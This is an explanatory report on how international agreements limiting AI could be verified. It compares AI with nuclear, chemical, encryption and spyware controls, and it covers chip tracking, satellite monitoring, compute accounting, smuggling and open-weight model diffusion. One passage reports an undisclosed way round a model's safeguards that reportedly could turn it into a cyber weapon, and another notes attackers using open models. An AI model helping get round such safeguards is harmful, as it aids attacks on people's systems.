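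Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments instead limit behaviour, whose effects others can see, even though they could respond only after the damage was done. The Geneva Protocol took this approach to poison gas, but the approach works less well for AI. Investigators can recognise a gas attack by its injuries and chemical traces, but they cannot tell from a crater whether a program ranked the target or whether an officer approved it. A rule against a particular result, such as an attack on a hospital, would be easier to police, but the laws of war already forbid such attacks however the attacker chose the target.

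A more promising idea is to use several lines for different jobs, as the chemical convention does. Its quantity thresholds determine which factories must report and which ones inspectors visit, while legality depends on purpose. An AI treaty could use compute to select data centres for inspection, use capability tests to select models for closer study, and prohibit only particular purposes or weapons. The firm would have some reporting to do but could keep its model. Inspectors would still have to find out what the army was doing with its copy. They would have less evidence than chemical inspectors do, because a nerve agent can leave traces in a factory long after production stops, whereas an army can delete its logs or never keep any.

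## Can compliance be checked?

Inspectors can check compliance with a treaty without seeing everything in a country if whatever the treaty forbids must pass a point they can watch. From 1988 to 2001, about thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. The INF Treaty had banned the SS-20 missile, and the Americans were checking that no more came out. Soviet inspectors, and later Russian ones, watched the trucks leaving a Hercules plant in Utah.

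*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors monitored a missile factory without going inside. A monitored fence forced anything large enough to be a banned missile through a few gates, where the inspectors measured or weighed it, and X-rayed it if they were still unsure. The factory could keep making permitted missiles without revealing how it made them. A plant that makes AI chips could have similar gates, but they would be useless at a laboratory that trains models, because a model can be copied out over any cable.

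### How nuclear inspectors work

No fence could enclose all the missiles, submarines and bombers that START I (1991) and New START limited, so these treaties relied on declarations. Each country reported how many weapons it had, of which types and at which bases, and the other sent inspectors to compare the reports with what they found. Reporting in such detail makes it harder to lie. If Russia had declared only a national total, American inspectors would have had to visit many of its bases to disprove it. With a figure for each base, a single visit could be enough. Suppose that each visit had a one-in-ten chance of exposing a false figure. The 18 visits a year that New START allowed would then expose at least one with a probability of

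1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Between visits, each country watched the other with satellites. The treaties forbade jamming them or hiding mobile missiles under nets, and a country sometimes had to open roofs so that the other's satellites could see inside.

The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly tracks nuclear material. Governments declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors count the containers, tip them to test their weight and take samples. They leave seals and cameras so that they do not have to recount everything on the next visit. They also compare buildings with their plans, during construction and afterwards, to check for changes that would make a violation easier to hide. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

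These methods are good at showing whether material has left a declared plant, but they reveal little about undeclared ones. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Agreements called Additional Protocols then gave the agency wider powers to visit other places and wipe surfaces for nuclear particles. The agency also looks for inconsistencies in governments' accounts. For example, Syria said it had bought barite, a heavy mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the agency thought was a secret reactor.

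Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking non-proliferation, missile limits and nuclear test bans, though their weaker predecessors did fail, as in Iraq. An undiscovered violation would not appear in this record. Detecting a violation has also not always saved a treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and five years later the treaty ended with the missile in service.

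### What else inspectors learn

Monitoring at Votkinsk worked partly because the Americans agreed to learn very little. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections have to reveal enough for a rival to notice cheating, but not so much that the rival could use the information to attack. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the countries arm instead. The "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe later described for dual-use technology is the worst form of this problem.

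Coe and Vaynman express the argument as a model in which one country might arm in secret while another watches. If we ignore the discount they apply to future gains, the first country will keep the agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheater loses if caught. G is the gain from having the new weapon rather than facing punishment without it, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

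An example with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Let S be 20, G be 60 and k be 1. If a round of secret arming has a 10% chance of success, the rival needs to detect at least 17% of unsuccessful attempts. If that chance rises to 30%, the rival needs to detect at least 79%. An army can convert a civilian model in hours, so an agreement on military uses of AI would need very good detection, and probably very open inspections.

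The model's other condition is an upper limit on openness. In Coe and Vaynman's most striking example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA, which was trying to have him overthrown, had placed people in the inspection teams. Inspectors who learned enough about that office to confirm that the weapons were gone would also have learned how to reach Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Investigators later suggested that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, though he may have had both motives.

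Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because it feared that France would see how weak it was and stop relying on Britain's promise of protection. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this weakness the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce the INF Treaty, then decided that it would not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two countries settled for monitoring the gates of a few plants and using a sensor that identified banned missiles without exposing the design of permitted ones.

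Disclosing the location of a data centre is probably tolerable. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Model weights are far more sensitive, because an inspector who copies them has acquired the model, while one who learns where a missile is kept has not acquired the missile. Inspectors will therefore need a way to check work on a model without being able to take it.

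### Two centuries of agreements

Many arms-control agreements do not provide for inspections. Researchers at a workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026 sorted 128 agreements, signed between 1817 and 2021, by how compliance was checked. Nearly 40% had no oversight, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues. The others provided for consultation, self-reporting by the parties, or verification by someone else. Governments signed 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

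The naval limits of the 1920s worked without inspectors because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction. Wan, Tefera and colleagues conclude that nothing slows the collapse of agreements without enforcement, but a treaty may lack oversight either because governments did not want it or because they did not need it. The 40% includes treaties of both kinds.

They also give two explanations for the boom of the 1990s. One is that verification requires mutual trust at a time of great danger. The other is that the best systems arose when enemies had no other way to know whether the other side was cheating. The second seems more likely, since countries that trust each other have less reason to send inspectors. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* adds that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make rivals more willing to agree.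 The INF Treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev signed two years after coming to power, fits this well.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to study who inspects whom in 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more parties, an international body inspected them 47% of the time. These bodies used cameras, seals and other remote equipment eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. Only treaties between two countries had clauses protecting satellites and other national technical means from interference.

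Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for AI, with continuous remote monitoring and visits when something looks wrong. The inspectorate would have trouble hiring because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

In *Trust but Quantify*, a third Uppsala group (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using factors such as the number of checks and how far inspectors could go. START I scored highest with 59, followed by New START with 57 and the INF Treaty with 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The group found that politics explained the unusual cases better than the danger of the weapon did, and that treaties with many parties had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

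The exact scores deserve little weight, because the researchers chose how much each feature counts. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17, below the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the treaty lets its parties inspect any station at any time and the convention has no inspectors. But the general result is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's history. For a limit on AI to have strong inspections, the United States and China will probably have to negotiate them with each other before other countries join.

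### How large a site must inspectors find?

A ceiling on training compute is the AI rule that most resembles these treaties, because large training runs need a lot of hardware. Researchers often measure hardware in H100s. In training, an H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, would then take

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days,

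which is 1,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 10²⁶ would take 100,000 chips for the same time. (MIRI's commentary assumes less precise arithmetic at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would shorten these times by 60%.)

A developer with fewer chips can also take longer. The table assumes that each chip, with its share of the server and network, draws 1.4 kilowatts.

| Training run | Chips to finish in 29 days | Power | Chips to finish in a year | Power |
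|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 | 14 MW | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 | 140 MW | 8,000 | 11 MW |

A site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to overlook. When SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 reached that size in September 2024, it was the largest AI data centre in the world, according to the research group Epoch AI. Eighty H100s fit in ten servers, which could stand in the back room of an office. They would need about a year to do the computation that 100,000 could do in seven hours. A year is a long time in AI, but a government that expected a treaty to last for decades might be willing to wait.

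The difficulty of the search therefore depends largely on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10²⁶ operations, inspectors could miss every cluster of a few hundred chips without much harm. Missing them would do much more harm if the ceiling is 10²⁴, so MIRI's low ceiling adds safety but requires a much more intrusive search.

### Finding the chips and the buildings

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that no large amount of computing has gone undeclared. The paper proposes six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, could reveal a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. The table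 below adds chip counts, satellite images and visits. Its last column follows the judgments of researchers in 2024 and 2025.

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets it may reveal | Was it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | Missing chips | How much computing power a country has, and where | Yes, with inspectors and cameras |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Little that rivals cannot already see | Yes |
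| Visits to data centres | Chips that do not match the register | Layout, equipment, and anything inspectors happen to see | Yes |
| Reports from the chips themselves | Chips that have moved, or undeclared work | Rough location, and records of the work | Partly, but not secure against a government |
| Network devices and power meters | Work that does not match the declaration | Possibly code and data, unless a sealed device does the analysis | No |
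| Repeating parts of a training run | False accounts of training | Code, data and weights, unless both sides trust the computers | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Whatever the person knows | Yes, but with uncertain results |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it left, much as they watched the gates at Votkinsk. They would then confirm its arrival at a declared data centre and use cameras to make sure it stayed there, all with existing technology.

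Counting AI chips requires inspectors to cover every important maker, not only Nvidia, and to find the chips already sold. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. It also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year, but Huawei's factories are in China, where American export controls give no one the right to count chips.

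A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within ten milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and someone who extracted the key could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. Scher and Thiergart think most chips need better protection against this.

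Satellite images can help check a count of AI chips. Epoch AI followed the construction of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, using seven high-resolution images, company statements and other public evidence. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the opening of the first building to June 2025, partly from the coloured streaks that spinning cooling fans leave in an image. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips.

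Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the power estimate comes from the number and size of the cooling units. Epoch compared it with the capacity of the electrical substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). These two figures differ by about a third, which suggests how rough such estimates are. The images also cannot show which chips are inside, so Epoch had to infer that from Huawei's sales.

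The largest American sites are several times as big. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, partly because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity.

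Inspectors could also look for unexplained demand on the power grid, but some data centres are building their own supply. The Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia plans to get more than 60% of the electricity for its first two phases from its own wind farms, backed by batteries (Tom's Hardware, *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*). Much of this power would not appear in grid records, though the turbines would be easy to see in satellite images.

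### Checking what the chips do

With 81,000 H100-equivalents working at the speed assumed above, Horinger could finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. Even inspectors who visited every week could miss it, so they would need a record of what the chips had done between visits.

Scher and Thiergart call one solution "compute accounting". The operator lists every job, and inspectors confirm enough of the list to show that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run. Inspectors could estimate the chips' total work by metering their power supply. So that inspectors could confirm a training job, the operator would save copies of the weights at intervals, along with the code and data used between them. Inspectors would then repeat the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and check whether it produced the next set of saved weights.

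The share of a site's work that inspectors must account for depends on the ceiling and the size of the site. Horinger has about 2.4 million chip-days available in 30 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs 29,000 of them, or 1.2%, so inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of the site's work to rule one out. At Colossus 2, which is about 14 times as large, they would have to account for more than 99.9%. Ordinary faults and idle time might exceed a margin that small. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations, they would have to account for about 92% of the work at Colossus 2. They would not have to account for any at Horinger, which could not finish such a run in a month.

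Low ceilings cause problems at both the largest and smallest sites. The MIRI draft's rule that operators switch off unverified chips is logical but could leave a lot of expensive hardware idle. Negotiators could reduce the difficulty by dividing large data centres into separately monitored sections.

Inspectors also need somewhere to repeat the training. An American company would not send its weights to a Chinese computer, and China would not trust a result from an American one. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides help to secure. Nobody had yet shown that such a cluster could withstand attack by a determined government. A cheater might also prepare false code and data that would pass the test.

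Another approach is to prevent chips from working together on training. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. An outside connection of 10 megabytes a second could carry about 2.5 million tokens of text a second, enough for the group to serve many customers. But groups that train a model together must exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full update is about 140 gigabytes and would take nearly four hours to send, and training requires many thousands of updates.

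Limiting the connection needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code. However, developers are learning to train models with less communication, by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. The limit would then have to fall, which could eventually interfere with ordinary use.

More ambitious designs attach a sealed processor to each chip. It would examine the chip's memory, compare it with the declared job, and report only whether the two matched. Tampering would destroy the chip. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Like the sensor at the missile plants, such a device would show compliance and little else. But the United States and China would each have to believe that the other had not hidden a back door in it, and it would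 be attached to chips that hold their most valuable secrets.

Whistleblowers can reveal violations without any new monitoring equipment. A large training project requires engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it, and interviews can turn up contradictions between their accounts. Yet the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and operated for about fifteen years before an insider exposed it. An AI project might need only a few hundred people, and a government could choose the most loyal. The risk of exposure gives cheats good reason to worry, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance.

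Baker is fairly optimistic that, with preparation, checking large-scale training could pose no worse problems than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Governments would first have to develop inspection methods that protect secrets, then start with a limited system they could expand. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. This advice is sensible, but governments may have less time to follow it with AI. The rules for chemical inspections have changed little since 1997, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI's abilities to change every 6 to 24 months.

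### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing the company's chips "are being smuggled", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell machines containing them to data centres and cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Huang said the chips are diverted somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any.

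Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch drew on indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on that adjustment. In its middle case, Epoch assumes that investigators detect a quarter of diverted chips, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion.

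By the arithmetic above, 660,000 H100s could carry out six runs of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. But many of these chips passed through dealers who sold anywhere from a few to a few thousand, so they are not all in one secret data centre. Selling them is legal inside China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from the Chinese government, which could declare them under a treaty. The smuggling is strong evidence that the United States cannot count China's chips through sales records alone. It is weaker evidence that a count would fail under a treaty in which China helped, though a Chinese government that wanted to cheat could start with the chips missing from American records.

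A count can reveal that chips are missing without showing where they went, as happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. According to press reports cited by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at its sites. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of its inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the Justice Department is investigating. A treaty inspector would at least have had a right to see the shipments, and a refusal would itself have been a violation.

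Customs records offer another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A similar discrepancy, in that case missing growth medium, exposed Iraq's germ-weapons programme. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to look, but it doesn't identify which data centre received the machines.

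Huang has promised the Senate that Nvidia will use tracking software called Fleet Intelligence to reduce smuggling. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, whose 2025 version would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. These measures could provide some of the verification tools a future treaty would need. But China would hardly accept an American company's software as a neutral inspector, and inspectors would still need other ways to find existing chips.

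Even a perfect count of the chips in China would miss some of the computing that Chinese developers use. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, citing reports that they use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Much of this remote use is currently legal. A treaty would have to require checks on both the chips and the customers of data centres in such countries, or a developer could do abroad what it had promised not to do at home.

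### Hidden sites and finished models

To train a forbidden model in secret, a government would need chips that inspectors had never recorded, a building, electricity and people who kept quiet. Each of these creates a chance of discovery, and the combined chance is much higher for a project with 100,000 chips than for one with 80. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, so today's missing chips will soon be a tiny share of the total, but they could still be used to exceed a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations.

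Inspectors have much less to look for once training is over. Running a model takes about two operations for each weight and each token. If an army used a 70-billion-weight model to read 10,000 tokens of reports about an enemy convoy, this would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which one H100 could do in around four seconds. A system designed to watch thousands of chips over several months would not detect it.

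Inspectors would notice people running a model only if they ran a very large number of copies at once. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose keeping the weights inside closely monitored data centres and checking the model's work there. That could help with a model whose weights have never left those data centres, but not with one that people have already downloaded.

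## Can AI software be contained once it exists?

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and secretly took them apart before it opened its nuclear plants to full international inspection in 1991. Inspectors could still check its account by comparing records of how much enriched uranium it had produced with the amount it had left. The figures were close enough to suggest that it had not kept a bomb.

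Inspectors could not track copies of an AI model by measuring materials, because copying the weights uses up nothing they could measure. If a treaty required states to destroy a model, inspectors would have to take the states' word that no copies remained, unless they had watched the weights since training and knew that no copy had left a monitored building.

### How a capability gets out

AI software spreads most simply when its developer publishes the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can then no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded or withdraw the model.

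Software can also be stolen. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A month later someone used one of them in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The NSA could not recall the published copies. A patch that Microsoft had released two months before the attack protected the computers that had installed it. A stolen AI model would be harder to deal with, since no single patch would protect people from everything it could do.

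Size gives the largest models some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so if a laboratory limited its outgoing connection to one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy the model over the network. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which requires no access to the stronger model's weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier language model's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute someone else had already used to train the original. Distillation could therefore make a limit on training compute less effective, because a small, legal training run can reproduce abilities from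 a large one.

Published methods are probably the hardest to contain. Researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public 2017 paper, and their competitors built on it. A rule about model weights would not have stopped those competitors, which is why MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, under the same regulations as tanks and missiles. Americans could use it freely at home but needed a State Department licence to export it. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for the NSA to try them all.

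The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, the State Department decided that a textbook containing encryption code could be exported but a floppy disk with the same code could not. So in 1997 PGP's supporters exported its code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned into a computer.

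Phil Karn, the engineer who had asked about the disk, sued and lost in a district court in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, won in May 1999, when a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech because they made people ask permission before publishing code. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court held, in law professor Peter Junger's case, that the Constitution protects source code as speech. None of the three cases reached the Supreme Court.

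By then the controls had lost much of their purpose. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so foreign customers could buy elsewhere, and American companies complained that they were losing sales. Faster computers had also made the permitted keys insecure, and online shops needed stronger encryption. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using 250 networked workstations, and a year later a campaign group broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and let people post open-source encryption code online if they notified officials.

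For years, the controls kept most foreigners on weak encryption. Anyone determined to get strong encryption could have it, but most people abroad used whatever came with their web browser, which was the weak export version. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys.

Encryption is a good precedent for published AI methods and small models, which a capable person can also reproduce or share. It is a poor precedent for frontier training, which requires a data centre, while Bernstein needed only mathematics and an ordinary computer for his encryption work.

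### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its control lists. Its members wanted to restrain companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, after researchers had found the companies' spyware on the devices of activists in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

The drafters defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and then extracts data or makes the device run instructions from outside. Because security researchers write such code every day to test defences, the drafters left the software itself uncontrolled. They controlled the systems that generate, deliver or operate it, along with the technology for developing it.

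The word "technology" caused much of the trouble because in export law it includes know-how. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's program and explains how to exploit it may be handing over controlled know-how. When the United States published a draft of its own rule in 2015, companies and researchers objected that they would need licences to report flaws across borders or discuss them with colleagues abroad. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

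The United States dropped the draft and asked the other members to reopen the text. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software entry to tools that command and control intrusion software. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The revision treats the same knowledge differently depending on its purpose, which is easier in licensing than in arms inspection because a seller usually knows its customer. Licensing can also hurt a company, as when Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But hackers had stolen and published the company's files in 2015, and criminals were using some of its exploits within days. Italy could do nothing about copies of the stolen code.

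The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in February 2024, tries to restrain the same market without listing forbidden code. In Paris in April 2025, more than 20 governments endorsed its main product, a voluntary code of practice for states. They promised to license exports carefully, keep their own use of hacking tools lawful and under oversight, and favour responsible suppliers when buying. Israel, home of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, was not among them.

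Even a voluntary code has some leverage over spyware, because spyware needs updates to keep working. Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws it relies on, so a customer that loses its supplier soon has a tool that doesn't work on new phones. An army that downloads an AI model, however, needs nothing more from the developer. The model will fall behind newer ones, but it will keep its original capabilities.

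### Two American attempts to control models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put model weights on the export-control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models with public weights and closed models less powerful than the best public one. The exemptions were sensible, since a licence is pointless for a file anyone can download. They also meant that the rule would cover fewer closed models each time a company published the weights of a better model.

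The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the administration promised a replacement. The episode shows how easily one country can abandon a limit it has not promised anyone it would keep. It is not evidence about whether controls on model weights work, because nobody had to comply with this one.

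The second attempt was much more abrupt. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or to give any foreign national access to them, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

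The government was worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon had reportedly demonstrated. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said it could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

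The 2025 rule covered model weights, while the 2026 order also covered access to a model whose weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. It is doubtful that such access counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software remotely is not an export unless the underlying technology or source code is transferred. The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary compiled programs, yet the rules still let foreigners in the United States have them.

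Whatever its legal merits, the order showed that a government can cut off a hosted model's users worldwide in an evening. No arms-control measure has removed a capability from so many people so quickly. But the order worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and was subject to American law. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the order would have had almost no effect. The actual order also cut off American hospitals and banks along with foreign spies.

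### How far behind are the open models?

Since January 2026, public models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. In its most recent estimate for computer hacking, dated 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

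AISI got a similar result in July with an earlier version, GLM-5.2. The model matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models. AISI cautions that the newer figures do not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. If the usual gap held, they would be catching up with it about now.

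These lags depend on the test used to measure them. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* includes a case in which Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, took around ten months to close a gap. Even ten months is short by the standards of arms control. Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after the United States did, with help from scientists who had worked on the American one.

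People disagree about how much of the catching up is due to distillation. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July. They have a point, because developers everywhere distil their own models, and distilling someone else's is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. In November, Reuters reported that an American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

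If the American view is right, the gap between leaders and followers depends partly on how freely the leaders sell access, and tighter checks on customers could widen it. If followers catch up mostly through skill and published research, such checks would achieve little. Under either explanation, followers would slow down if the leaders did, because they would have fewer new models and methods to learn from.

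Attackers already use open models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones, according to CyberScoop. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Because access can be resold, keeping a model's weights on a server does not keep out every unwelcome user.

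### Why a fixed ceiling drifts

A fixed ceiling on training compute weakens as developers learn to reach the same ability with less computation. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves g-fold each year, then after t years it needs

C ÷ gᵗ.

It fits under a fixed ceiling L once

t = log(C ÷ L) ÷ log g.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and a treaty sets the ceiling at 10²⁴, as MIRI's draft does, leaving a hundredfold margin. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10 for g, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 50. This was Ho's personal view rather than the institute's, and Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

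| Yearly gain (g) | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 2 years |
| 50 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years |

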